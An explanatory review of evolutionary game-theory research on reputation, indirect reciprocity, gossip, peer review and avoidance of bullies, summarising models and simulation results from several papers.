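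McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, asked whether having to pay to check a partner's record could explain why people in experiments differ so much in trustworthiness. In their game, the first player can decline to trust the second, which gives both a modest payoff. If the first player trusts and the second honours that trust, both earn more. If the second player betrays it, the second player gets 1 and the first gets nothing. Second players differ in how often they honour trust, and first players can pay to see some of a partner's past decisions.

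When first players could not check second players' past decisions, trust disappeared. When they could see one past decision, checking survived only if random mutation kept second players varied enough for a check to be informative. With two past decisions visible, two kinds of second player could coexist in the model: one that never honoured trust, and one that honoured it often enough to be trusted after a check while still exploiting some partners. Both kinds did equally well, and the difference between them kept checking worthwhile.

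With other payoffs the population cycled. Trustworthy second players made it safe to trust without checking, so unconditional trusters spread. They were easy to exploit, so trustworthiness fell and first players who always declined took over. With few unconditional trusters left to exploit, the remaining checkers gave the advantage back to trustworthy players. McNamara and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of parameters for each level of information. Lasting variety in strategies and endless change both became more common as the number of visible decisions rose from two to four.

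In all of these models, the agent that pays for a check gets the benefit. Many reputation systems instead give everyone the same list of scores, which somebody has to pay to maintain. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (2016) compares agents who pay for assessment with agents who use the scores without paying. In its basic model, the non-payers always earn more, and the payers die out however low the cost is. Without some other support for shared information, vigilance can therefore disappear instead of settling at a useful level.

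### Cooperators, discriminators and defectors

Discriminators, agents that help only those with a good record, can become less common even when checking records doesn't reduce their payoff. In a population without defectors, they behave the same way as unconditional cooperators and earn the same payoff, so their share can drift up or down by chance.

Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, worked out what happens when defectors enter a population of unconditional cooperators and discriminators. In their simplest case, pairs play the donation game repeatedly, and the discriminators play Tit for Tat. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and an average of 20 rounds, their formulas give two thresholds. If more than about 35% of the population are discriminators, defectors do worse than everyone else from the start. Between about 3% and 35%, defectors at first grow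 by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, but as the cooperators run out, defectors meet mostly discriminators and die out. If fewer than about 3% are discriminators, defectors take over.

A failed invasion thus leaves the population better protected because it removes many of the easy victims. Brandt and Sigmund conclude that cooperators are safe only if defectors try to invade often enough. If attempts are too rare, the share of discriminators has time to drift low enough for an invasion to succeed.

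Mistakes turn this drift into a cycle. When one Tit for Tat player fails to help by accident, its partner retaliates, and the two can lose many rounds of cooperation to further retaliation. Unconditional cooperators don't retaliate, so they do slightly better among discriminators. Defectors exploit unconditional cooperators, and discriminators hold off defectors, which restarts the cycle. If one move in a hundred goes wrong in either direction, the same parameters give a balance of about 55% unconditional cooperators, 36% discriminators and 9% defectors. The population circles this point without approaching it, as long as discriminators stay above roughly 4%.

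Indirect reciprocity works differently. As before, q is the chance that a partner knows an agent's reputation and δ the chance of another round. Let ε be the chance that intended help fails. Discriminators help anyone whose record they don't know. All three strategies then earn the same when the share of discriminators is

$$z^* = \frac{c}{b\,\delta\,q\,(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With q = 0.8 and the other numbers as before, z* is about 44%. Unconditional cooperators earn most above that share, because helping attracts enough help in return to outweigh what the helper gives up, while defectors earn most below it. Discriminators always earn an amount in between, because they help less often than unconditional cooperators and so receive less help. In this model, a discriminator that refuses to help a known defector gets a bad record itself. Roberts also blames this weakness for the instability of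 cooperation under such scoring.

At z*, the other 56% of the population can be any mixture of cooperators and defectors, so the equilibria form a line. On part of the line the population recovers from small disturbances, and on the rest a small loss of discriminators leads to universal defection. Chance moves the population along the line, and nothing pulls it back to a safe mixture. The three strategies may coexist for a long time, but Brandt and Sigmund conclude that even tiny random shocks will eventually lead to universal defection, with either direct or indirect reciprocity.

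### The option of walking away

In the cycles so far, agents who distrust a partner can only refuse to help. If they can also leave, they have another way to limit what a defector takes from them. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Reputation-Based Voluntary Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a single Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, P = S = 0 and T between 1 and 2. An agent can pay m to see whether its partner is a defecting type. If it then leaves, it receives a fixed payment e and the partner gets nothing.

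The model has four strategies. Cooperators and defectors never check. Cooperative exiters check, leave if the partner is a defecting type, and otherwise cooperate. Defective exiters also check and leave defecting types, but they exploit everyone else. The table gives the payoff of the strategy in each row.

| | Cooperator | Defector | Cooperative exiter | Defective exiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
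| Defector | T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperative exiter | 1 − m | e − m | 1 − m | e − m |
| Defective exiter | T − m | e − m | −m | e − m |

If everyone can meet everyone, defectors take over when the cost of checking, m, is larger than the payoff from leaving, e, but all four strategies can coexist when e is larger. A cooperative exiter differs from a cooperator only in that it loses m every time and gains e whenever it meets a defecting type, so the two earn the same when defecting types make up m/e of the population. For the buyers and sellers, this share is likewise the cost of a check divided by what the check saves.

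Shen and colleagues use T = 1.5, m = 0.4 and e = 0.6 as an example. Two thirds of the population are then defecting types, 22% are cooperators and 11% are cooperative exiters. Coexistence stops defection from taking over here, but every strategy earns only 1/3, whereas everyone would earn 1 under universal cooperation. The split between the two defecting types depends on the population's initial makeup, and the mixture is stable if defectors who never check make up at least 44% of the population.

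Shen and colleagues then placed 40,000 agents on networks where each had four neighbours and tended to copy those who earned more. The next table shows the results on a square lattice, a grid in which agents deal only with those next to them, again with T = 1.5 and m = 0.4. The last column shows the share of defecting types if everyone could meet everyone.

| Payment for leaving (e) | Strategies that persist on the lattice | Defecting types without a network |
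|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Defectors only | 100% |
| 0.4 | Cooperators, defectors, cooperative exiters | 100% |
| 0.5 | All four | 80% |
| 0.9 | Cooperators and both kinds of exiter | 44% |

At a payment of e = 0.4, defectors spread into groups of cooperators, cooperative exiters spread into groups of defectors, and cooperators then displace the exiters because they save the cost of checking. Each strategy therefore keeps shrinking in some places while growing in others. At 0.5, defective exiters join this cycle, and at 0.9 they drive out the defectors who never check. On random networks with the same number of neighbours, the highest payment instead makes the strategies' shares rise and fall across the whole population, and all four strategies survive.

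These results depend on agents seeing a partner's current strategy without error. Real reputations are based on past behaviour and are sometimes wrong, and the model does not cover how a defector might mislead a checker.

Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021), in *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game*, included a record of past actions in their model. They simulated 1,000 agents playing in groups of five. Each agent could contribute to a common pot (cooperate), take part without contributing (defect), or opt out for a small guaranteed payoff. The pot tripled in value before the participants shared it equally. Without reputation, agents cycled between the three choices. Defection spread when many agents cooperated, which made opting out the better choice. Once most agents had opted out, cooperating became the better choice again. Agents cooperated about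 20% of the time, defected about 20% of the time, and opted out about half the time.

Podder and colleagues then gave everyone a public reputation of 1 for contributing, 0 for opting out and −1 for defecting. Cooperation rose to about 40% of actions, but mainly because fewer agents opted out, and defection changed less. More than half the population ended up with one of two strategies. Both took part only if the average reputation of the other group members was above 0. One then contributed and the other free-rode, so reputation helped cooperators decide when to stay out but also helped defectors find people to exploit. Agents mostly switched back and forth between these two strategies, which earned similar payoffs.

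The gain disappeared when opting out damaged a reputation as much as defecting, or more. If both do equal damage, cooperators can't tell groups of cautious agents from groups of free-riders. If opting out does more damage, an agent that withdraws from a bad group looks worse than the free-riders it was avoiding. In either case, cooperation stayed near its original level and most of the population opted out.

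Coexistence may be less stable than these simulations suggest, because agents switched to a random strategy at a rate of 0.1, which kept bringing back strategies that imitation would have eliminated. Counting strategies can also overstate how much behaviour varies. When agents could also give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, several strategies survived together, but nearly all of them contributed whenever others did.

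### Lattices and shortcuts

A population's network affects how long different strategies last. In *Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition*, Yue, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared a square lattice with a small-world network, in which random long-distance ties connect distant neighbourhoods. Each of their 2,500 agents had a reputation between 0 and 2, which rose when the agent cooperated and fell when it defected. Two agents with above-average reputations played a more valuable game, while two at or below the average played an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Mixed pairs played the more valuable game with a fixed probability.

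Agents copied neighbours according to a weighted sum of payoff and reputation. When reputation had most of the weight, cooperation dominated. Cooperation fell sharply once the weight on payoff reached about 0.4 on the lattice and about 0.25 on the small-world network. The change was also more gradual on the lattice, so both strategies lasted under a wider range of conditions. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the lattice's local ties, which let groups of cooperators survive, while the small-world network's shortcuts spread changes quickly through the whole population.

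That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not rule out others. Agents in the small-world network had ten neighbours on average, compared with the usual four on a square lattice, and extra neighbours alone can make cooperation harder to sustain. In the simulations by Shen and colleagues, every agent had four neighbours, and the random networks, which had the shortest paths, were the most prone to swings. Reputation also has an unusual role in the model of Yue and colleagues, where agents copy a respected neighbour even if it earns less, so cooperation can spread without lowering defectors' payoffs.

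### When one strategy takes over

Even with reputation, defectors take over in several of these models. With indirect reciprocity, they do so from any mixed starting point if q is below the earlier threshold of c/b. Errors and the chance that play ends raise that threshold from 0.33 to about 0.35 with the numbers used above. In the model of Shen and colleagues, defectors also win when the cost of checking exceeds the payoff from leaving, unless a network protects the cooperators. They win on networks too when temptation is strong and the cost of checking is high.

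A cycle can also end with a single strategy. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) describes cycles in which the swings become more extreme and each strategy dominates for longer before the next replaces it. In an infinite population, the losing strategies shrink to tiny fractions and recover, but in a population of 1,000, a strategy dies out when its share falls below one in a thousand, and the cycle stops unless somebody reintroduces it.

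Cooperation can also take over if something keeps vigilance from fading. *A tale of two defectors* studies a rule that lets agents refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing their own good standing. It finds that cooperation based on this rule is evolutionarily stable even when agents make mistakes, meaning that rare newcomers with other strategies cannot spread. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* examines a rule under which observers don't judge how an agent treats someone with a bad image. Discriminators then always do better than unconditional cooperators, because they don't use up resources helping defectors, and refusing doesn't hurt their reputations. The unconditional cooperators disappear, and the population ends up with only discriminators or only defectors, depending on where it started. The paper finds similar dynamics under three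 other rules, but under simple scoring, which marks down every refusal, it finds the slow drift towards universal defection that Brandt and Sigmund describe.

One strategy can take over so slowly that several seem to coexist. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents learn by trial and error while reputation feeds back into what they learn. Clusters of agents with high reputations form gradually, and cooperation comes to dominate only after about 100,000 steps. Someone who stopped the simulation much earlier could have mistaken a population still moving toward cooperation for a lasting mixture.

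## Who learns of a defection and how they judge it

In many of the models described so far, all agents see the same record and draw the same conclusion from it. In practice, agents miss some defections, hear of others second-hand and disagree about what they mean. They can also mistake a refusal to help a known defector for defection.

### Judging a justified refusal

Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, divide a social norm into two parts. An action rule determines whom an agent helps, usually those with a good reputation. An assessment rule determines how onlookers then change the agent's own reputation. The simplest assessment rule, image scoring, considers only whether the agent helped. Others also consider whom it helped or refused. Santos, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Social Network Interventions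 to Prevent Reciprocity-driven Polarization*, define four common rules for reputations that are either good or bad:

| Assessment rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

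Suppose everyone knows that Dan is a defector, and Ann refuses to help him. Under simple standing and stern judging, she keeps her good reputation. Under image scoring, her reputation becomes bad, like those of the discriminators in Brandt and Sigmund's model, and so does that of the next agent who refuses her. If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 3, Ann saves 1 by refusing Dan but forgoes 3 if her next partner refuses her. She would then do better to help Dan, so he escapes his penalty. Under shunning, her reputation becomes bad whether or not she helps him.

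Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched a larger set of norms, in which onlookers also consider the agent's own earlier reputation. They combined 256 such assessment rules with 16 action rules and found eight successful combinations, now known as the "leading eight", which include simple standing and stern judging. In all eight, helping a good agent earns a good reputation, refusing one earns a bad reputation, and a good agent can refuse a bad one and keep its good reputation. The eight differ in how they judge a good agent that helps a bad one, and a bad agent that helps or refuses another bad one.

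*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) reports that populations using these norms cooperate fully and resist invasion by other norms when all information is public. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) characterises all the stable norms for public reputations, allowing for errors.

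### One error, several disagreements

The leading eight do much worse when agents form their own opinions. Under stern judging, for example, suppose Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev all start with good reputations. Ann helps Carla, but Ben mistakes this for a refusal and marks Ann as bad. Dev then helps Ann. Carla approves, but Ben sees Dev helping a bad agent and marks him as bad too. When Ben later refuses to help Ann, he thinks he is justified, but Carla and Dev mark him as bad for refusing a good agent. They now disagree about Ann, Dev and Ben, although nobody tried to cheat.

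*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations of such disagreements for all eight norms. *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) gives the details. In one set of simulations, 30 agents followed the norm, 30 always cooperated and 30 always defected. Agents saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of what they saw. After two million interactions, followers of stern judging had essentially random opinions of everyone. Followers of another norm, called judging, considered everyone bad. With the other six norms, agents could still tell cooperators from defectors, but errors multiplied. In similar simulations of one of these six, Schmid and colleagues found that followers considered each other bad 11.6% of the time, more than twice the error rate, and considered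 defectors good 7.5% of the time.

Hilbe and colleagues then let 50 agents copy more successful strategies, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Defectors predominated against four of the eight norms. Under the judging norm, nobody cooperated. Two norms survived at moderate frequencies, and only one, consistent standing, became the most common strategy. Even when a norm survived, agents typically cooperated less than 70% of the time. The four norms that lost to defectors share a weakness that Schmid describes, which is that a defector can earn a good reputation by refusing to help another defector, without ever helping anyone.

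A more tolerant rule can limit the disagreement. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* finds that, when opinions are private, being able to help a bad agent without losing one's good name is crucial for good agents. Under such a rule, Ben would have had no reason to mark Dev down. Only four of the leading eight have this rule, and consistent standing is not one of them. Tolerance probably has a drawback, because agents who help everyone, including defectors, also keep their good names and can displace those who discriminate.

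Generosity is less useful. When observers in the simulations by Schmid and colleagues overlooked 5% of the acts they would normally condemn, followers of the norm judged each other bad more often (12.5% of the time) and judged defectors good more often (13.9%). Each observer decides privately whether to overlook an act, which creates more disagreement. Occasionally helping an agent with a bad reputation worked slightly better, but did not produce high cooperation when errors were common.

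### How much gossip restores agreement

If agents disagree because each has seen something different, they can gossip to reduce the disagreement. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip they need. Under stern judging without gossip, any two agents have an even chance of agreeing about a third, and any agent has an even chance of seeming good to its next partner. A defector therefore receives help half the time and gives none, for an average payoff of b/2, where b is the value of help to the recipient. A discriminator receives as much help but also gives it half the time, losing c each time, so it earns (b − c)/2, which is less than the defector earns however large b is.

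In the model, agents alternate between observing others for themselves and gossiping. In each round of gossip, every agent adopts a randomly chosen peer's opinion of each other agent. After T rounds among N agents, disagreement has shrunk by a factor of e^(−τ), where τ = T/N. Let β be the benefit of help divided by its cost, u the chance that an onlooker misjudges an act, and β* the lowest ratio at which cooperation is stable with fully public reputations. Discriminators can then keep out rare defectors if β exceeds β* and τ exceeds

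$$\tau^* = \ln\left[\left(2-\frac{\beta}{\beta-\frac{1}{2(1-u)}}\right)\frac{\beta}{\beta-\beta^*}\right]$$

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) derives the same threshold from a more general theory. Kawakatsu and colleagues also prove that peer gossip is equivalent to agents sometimes consulting a single shared source. The table applies their formulas to a population of 100 in which onlookers misjudge 2% of acts and agents who intend to help fail to do so 2% of the time.

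| Benefit divided by cost | Rounds of peer gossip needed | Equivalent chance of consulting the shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51 | 63% |
| 2 | 34 | 54% |
| 3 | 21 | 43% |
| 5 | 12 | 33% |
| 10 | 6 | 24% |

With a ratio of 5, gossip has to settle only about 11% of disagreements to make cooperation stable, but high cooperation takes much more gossip. By the model's equations, discriminators consider each other good about 56% of the time at the threshold, 70% after 40 rounds of gossip and 90% after 100 rounds, compared with 96% when reputations are fully public. Universal defection remains stable, so gossip may not help a population that starts with too many defectors.

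### When gossip stays local

In that model, anyone can gossip with anyone. In *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks*, Majewski and Giardini (2024) try to make gossip travel more as it does among colleagues. Their Gossip-Oriented Dilemma Simulator (GODS) places 16 to 36 agents on networks of friendship and antipathy recorded among real people. The agents play a trust game, in which one sends resources to another, the amount triples, and the recipient decides whether to return any. Cooperators refuse to cooperate with partners whose reputation is below a threshold. Defectors exploit their partners, in some versions after an initial period of good behaviour. Agents do not change type during a run.

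Majewski and Giardini compared two ways of spreading news about partners. With full information, every agent knew the average of everyone's experiences with a given partner. With local gossip, agents passed on a limited number of reports to their neighbours, depending on who liked whom and whether the news was good or bad. Cooperators ended up richer than defectors in 43% of cases with full information, compared with 31% with local gossip.

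Local gossip nevertheless made both groups richer. Cooperators who hadn't heard about a defector were more willing to trust it, and each transfer tripled in value. But cooperators gained only about 0.5 units on average, while defectors gained about 8, so ignorance increased both total wealth and the defectors' advantage. A simpler model of gossip, without the rules about friendship, gave similar results, so the main handicap was that news failed to reach everyone. Even scarce gossip was useful, though. Agents relying only on first-hand experience needed about ten times as many games for a well-chosen threshold to make a comparable difference.

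Cooperators did best relative to defectors when agents could also drop their worst partner and link to the best one they had heard of. Compared with random matching, this reduced the gap between the two groups' average resources by about 7 units, although overall dispersion was almost 3 units higher. The chosen partner could not refuse, so cooperators may have passed defectors on to one another.

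Local gossip can be enough if agents also interact locally, since the news only has to reach a defector's likely next partners. Neumann (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Contagious Reputation in Large-Scale Small-World Networks*, tested this with image scores in populations of up to 20,000. The recipient of an act always updated its opinion of the donor. Each of the recipient's neighbours then had a 50% chance of hearing about the act, and each of their neighbours had a 25% chance. Among 300 agents, all twelve strategies, from always helping to never helping, survived when 10% of the network's ties were random. The more helpful strategies died out when about 20% were random, because defectors had more partners who hadn't heard about them.

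With 20,000 agents and 5% random ties, all twelve strategies again survived. About 8.1% of agents always helped and 8.4% never did. This is weaker evidence for coexistence than it seems, because the updating rule favours equal shares, which would be 8.3% each. A strategy's numbers in the next generation depend on its average payoff, regardless of how many agents already use it, and the formula compresses differences between high payoffs, so an average of 10 gives a strategy less than 1% more followers than an average of 5.

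In close communities, an agent's reputation can also come to depend only on how it treats insiders. Santos and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents, typically in eight communities, who learned of each other's behaviour from neighbours. Under stern judging, when there were few ties between communities, agents cooperated with insiders, refused outsiders and condemned insiders who helped outsiders. An agent in such a population can exploit outsiders without losing its good reputation among insiders. Adding ties between communities restored general cooperation. Under image scoring or simple standing, agents cooperated less within their communities but needed fewer ties between communities to cooperate widely.

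### Defection or accident?

Even an accurate record of what an agent did may not reveal what it meant to do. *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on this problem with 384 students in Singapore. Groups of 12 played the Prisoner's Dilemma for at least 25 rounds. Each participant chose one action towards all their partners and could see each partner's last five actions. In half the groups, the computer reversed 15% of intended actions, and partners saw only the result. Each round, 9% of pairs could change their ties in groups with slow networks, and 50% could in groups with fast ones.

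The table shows the share of all possible pairs that were connected and in which both participants intended to cooperate.

| | Slow network | Fast network |
|---|---|---|
| No reversals | 25.5% | 28.5% |
| 15% of actions reversed | 14.4% | 19.8% |

Uncertainty significantly reduced cooperation in both kinds of network, while more frequent changes of partner had at most a marginal effect. In fast networks, uncertainty also made participants more likely to keep or propose ties to people who had cooperated at most once in the last five rounds. Defectors stayed connected to cooperators, who failed to form clusters of their own. An occasional defection could pass for an accident, and participants became less likely to answer defection with defection and more likely to defect when they had a good record themselves.

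Some of this leniency went further than the errors justified. Errors would make a participant who always tried to cooperate appear to defect at least twice in five rounds about 16% of the time, so a mixed record deserved some benefit of the doubt. But they would make that participant appear to defect at least four times only about 0.2% of the time.

### Good papers and careless reviews

An agent can also keep a good reputation by cooperating where others can see it and defecting where they can't. *The Miracle of Peer Review and Development in Science* (Righi and Takács, 2018) models peer review among 1,200 scientists who write papers and review each other's. Good papers and careful reviews take effort, and a careless reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection at random. An author earns 3 for a published bad paper, 2 for a published good one, 1 for a rejected bad one and nothing for a rejected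 good one.

The editor keeps a reputation score for each scientist. Good publications raise it, while bad publications and rejections lower it. Reviews affect it less, and only when publication reveals a paper's true quality, so nobody finds out when reviewers wrongly reject a good paper.

Under three of the editor's four policies, scientists who wrote bad papers and careless reviews took over the population. Under one of these three, the editor followed the more reputable reviewer whenever two disagreed, which gave that reviewer more influence but no higher payoff for reviewing well. Under the fourth policy, one favourable review was enough to qualify a paper for publication. More papers qualified than the journal could publish, so the editor chose among them by their authors' reputations, and some good authors survived.

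Righi and Takács then gave every published author a bonus that grew with the share of good papers in the journal. Good papers became the norm, but careful reviewing still died out. Scientists could build an excellent reputation through their papers while leaving the reviewing to chance. Careful reviewing did better in a version without the bonus, where the editor accepted or rejected some papers on the author's reputation alone. Some reviewers then took more care over papers by well-regarded authors, because those papers were more likely to be published and prove the reviewer right.

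### False gossip and collusion

*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* distinguishes lying from incomplete observation and from honest mistakes in passing on news. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that when agents sometimes make such mistakes, stable cooperation requires more gossip. Even unlimited gossip then does not match fully public reputations, unless the mistakes are biased in one direction. A bias towards good opinions reduces the amount of gossip needed. When mistakes are frequent, a strong bias towards bad opinions can also reduce it, because it leads everyone to the same view.

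Those biases affect all agents alike, but a liar can choose its targets, for instance by praising an accomplice or discrediting a victim. In another model, by Michele Gelfand and colleagues, agents behaved less selfishly because they feared gossip, but cooperation thrived only when the gossip was accurate (Stanford University, 2024).

Collusion can defeat a reputation system that, like the full-information version of GODS, averages everyone's reports. The agents in that model report honestly, but if ten victims gave a defector the lowest score, −1, and ten accomplices gave it the highest, +1, its average would be a neutral 0. The accomplices might be the defector itself under other names.

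One proposed remedy for conflicting opinions is a central monitor that broadcasts a single verdict on each agent, but if the monitor makes a mistake or lies, it misleads everyone. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead that agents keep a running score for each partner and consider the partner good if the score is above a threshold, so one false report does not necessarily change the verdict. Schmid and colleagues found that this kept cooperation stable even as errors became more common. Enough coordinated lies could still push a score across the threshold.

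Collusion in peer review can be subtler. Righi and Takács discuss tacit agreements in which scientists recognise reviewers who accepted their papers and later accept those reviewers' papers in return, whatever the quality of the work. Hiding authors' names from reviewers makes such deals harder to keep. But it also prevents reviewers from taking extra care over papers by reputable authors, and such care was one of the few ways that careful reviewing survived in the model.

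## How avoidance can strip aggressive agents of power

Agents can penalise a bad partner without gossip or ratings by not going back. That may not be enough if the partner has already used its gains to become powerful. Early human groups are usually thought to have controlled bullies by forming coalitions to punish, exile or kill them, which takes communication and planning. In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) asked whether agents could control bullies without coordinating, by learning separately whom to avoid. In their simulations, an agent that earns more can also become stronger, which can help it earn still more. Avoidance reverses this advantage only under certain conditions.

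### Hawks, doves and ranks

The agents play the hawk-dove game, which biologists use to study fights over food and territory. Two agents meet over a resource, and each either fights for it (hawk) or gives way (dove). Every agent has a rank, and when two hawks meet, the higher-ranked one gets a payoff f and the other gets nothing. The table shows what the agent in each row earns in the main simulations.

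| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays hawk | f if it outranks the other, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays dove | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A dove earns a payoff of 0.4, written dh, against a hawk. A weaker agent facing a hawk does better to give way, whereas an agent facing a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma does better to defect as well.

Each round, every agent visits one other agent and may host anywhere from none to all of the others. Agents can behave differently as hosts and as visitors, which allows them to settle on a convention. Under the host-guest convention, visitors play hawk and hosts play dove, and the ownership convention reverses this. Nobody fights under either convention, and an agent that hosts as often as it visits averages 0.7 per meeting. Without ranks or a convention, agents would play hawk half the time and average 0.5. A bully plays hawk in both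 roles. When others follow the host-guest convention, it gets 1 as a guest but refuses to give way as a host.

Agents learn by reinforcement, becoming more likely to repeat choices that brought high payoffs. Each agent keeps a weight for each strategy in each role and for each agent it could visit. Apart from occasional random errors, it chooses each option with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, all weights shrink by 1%, and the agent adds its latest payoffs to the weights of the options it used. A payoff's contribution to a weight therefore halves after about 69 rounds.

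With 20 agents, each agent starts with a weight of 1 on each of its 19 possible hosts, so it has a 5.3% chance of visiting any given host. If the chosen host gives way and the visitor earns 1, that host's weight rises to 1.99 while the others fall to 0.99, and the chance of a return visit rises to 10%. If the host fights and wins, the visitor earns nothing, all the weights fall to 0.99, and the chance stays at 5.3%. Bullies therefore lose visitors because other hosts reward those visitors, not because a lost fight drives them away by itself.

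Ranks are private and agents share no information, so each must learn for itself whom to avoid. The model therefore tests partner choice based on first-hand experience, not reputation. Foley and colleagues ran it with 20 agents for a million rounds and averaged the results over 200 runs with different random seeds.

### When nobody can avoid a bully

In the simplest version, agents visit each other at random and their ranks never change. When a visitor plays hawk, a host that outranks it gets dh = 0.4 by giving way and f by fighting. If f is below 0.4, even the strongest agent does better by giving way, and the whole population settles on one of the two conventions, each in about half of the runs. Once f reaches 0.4, the strongest agent loses nothing by playing hawk against everyone. This threshold, f ≥ dh, does not depend on population size or the other payoffs.

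Weaker agents win only some of their fights. An agent that outranks a share R of the others should always play hawk if

$$R \cdot f \ge dh$$

With 20 agents, this covers the top four at f = 0.5, the top seven at 0.6 and the top ten at 0.76. When there are few bullies, the rest can keep to a convention, and even the weakest agent can play hawk as a visitor because most hosts give way. But if more than half of its possible opponents always fight, the weakest agent does better to play dove in both roles. In the simulations, the convention broke down near f = 0.7, slightly below the calculated value. The population then split into two classes, with the top half always fighting and the bottom half always giving way.

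Fights were already common before the split. In a comparison of total payoffs at f = 0.6, both agents played hawk in 31% of random meetings. The formula implies a similar figure, with fights in about 35% of visits if seven of the 20 agents are bullies and all visitors play hawk.

Letting ranks follow accumulated payoffs makes no difference as long as meetings are random. Bullies earn more, so they keep the high ranks that let them go on earning more. This runaway advantage is mild because the winner of a fight gets f however far ahead it is. A bully's lead therefore grows steadily, whereas the lead in the toy calculation accelerates because it compounds.

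### When agents choose whom to visit

If agents can learn whom to visit, the strongest still become bullies once f reaches 0.4, but the convention never breaks down, even at f = 1. The share of bullies peaks at about 20% of the population at f = 0.7 and falls to about 15% at f = 0.9. At very high values of f, the top agent can take the full prize from anyone and visits everyone equally. The agents just below it then have more reason to give way at home.

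Above the threshold, the population always settles on the host-guest convention. The ownership convention would require weaker agents to give way when they visit, but every agent except the weakest can find somebody weaker to take from.

Agents learn to visit those they outrank, so the strongest agent has few visitors or none, and everyone visits the weakest. This reverses the link between power and income. Under the host-guest convention, an agent with k visitors earns 1 + 0.4k per round, so a bully without visitors earns 1 and a weak agent with five visitors earns 3. In the simulations at f = 0.6, the lowest-ranked agent earned the most, and income fell with each step up in rank. Inequality was lower than under random meetings but did not disappear.

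Bullies in this version become poorer, but they still win their fights, and because hosts cannot refuse visitors, they can still take 1 from a dove every round. Foley and colleagues write in their abstract that the competitive hierarchy "never forms", but their results describe a clear hierarchy in this version. The two statements agree only if the abstract refers to the split between fighters and doves that appears under random meetings.

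Weak hosts can become popular even in a model without ranks. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) describes an earlier model by the same four researchers, in which any host that began to lean towards dove attracted more visitors, who learned to play hawk against it. The network could end up as a star with one host at the centre. In the model with ranks, such hubs appeared after about 5,000 rounds and disappeared once most other hosts also gave way.

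### When winnings decide rank

In the final version, Foley and colleagues re-ranked the agents every 1,000 rounds by their accumulated payoffs. Popular hosts could now become powerful, and bullies could lose their power.

When f is 0.6, a host with three visitors a round earns 2.2 per round while it gives way. The average is about 1.4, so the host rises in rank until it is stronger than its visitors. When it then fights one of them by mistake, it wins 0.6, where giving way would have earned it 0.4. It learns to fight, and its income rises to 2.8. But its visitors now earn nothing from it and leave for other hosts, so it is left with only the 1 point from its own visit. More popular agents overtake it, and it begins to lose the fights it still has. Giving way then earns more again, visitors return, and the cycle restarts. Only its behaviour as a host changes, because agents play hawk on nearly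 every visit throughout.

An agent that could foresee its isolation might never turn aggressive. In the example, an aggressive agent gains 0.6 a round while its visitors stay and loses 1.2 a round once they have gone. But agents in the model learn only from payoffs they have already received, so the prospect does not deter them. Avoidance limits the bullies' lead by cutting their payoffs after they have turned aggressive.

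These cycles begin at the same threshold, f ≥ dh. A larger f makes them shorter, because strong agents turn aggressive sooner and lose their visitors sooner. The next table compares all four combinations of meetings and ranks above the threshold.

| | Random meetings | Agents choose whom to visit |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks never change | Bullies earn most | The weakest earn most, but bullies stay strong |
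| Ranks follow payoffs | Bullies earn most and stay strong | Ranks rotate, and payoffs even out over the run |

Leaders lose power only when agents can avoid them and power depends on past winnings. This turnover involves fights, because visitors discover that a host has become a bully by losing to it. About 11% of interactions end in a fight, compared with very few when ranks are fixed. If f is 0.6 and all other meetings pair a hawk with a dove, agents average about 1.31 points a round. They would average 1.40 with no fights and 1.15 with the 31% fight rate found under random meetings.

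### Equal over a million rounds

The "perfect equality" that Foley and colleagues describe holds only for payoffs added up over a long run. At any moment, some agents have many visitors and others have none. If four agents have 0, 1, 1 and 2 visitors, they earn 1, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.8 in that round, and the Gini coefficient is about 0.11. If they change places so that each spends a quarter of its time in each position, they all average 1.4 per round and the Gini coefficient of their total payoffs is 0.

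A million rounds may be longer than anyone can wait. At one round a day they would take about 2,700 years, and at one a minute just under two years. Agents in the model never die or leave, however little they earn. An agent that dropped out while isolated would not benefit from equality later.

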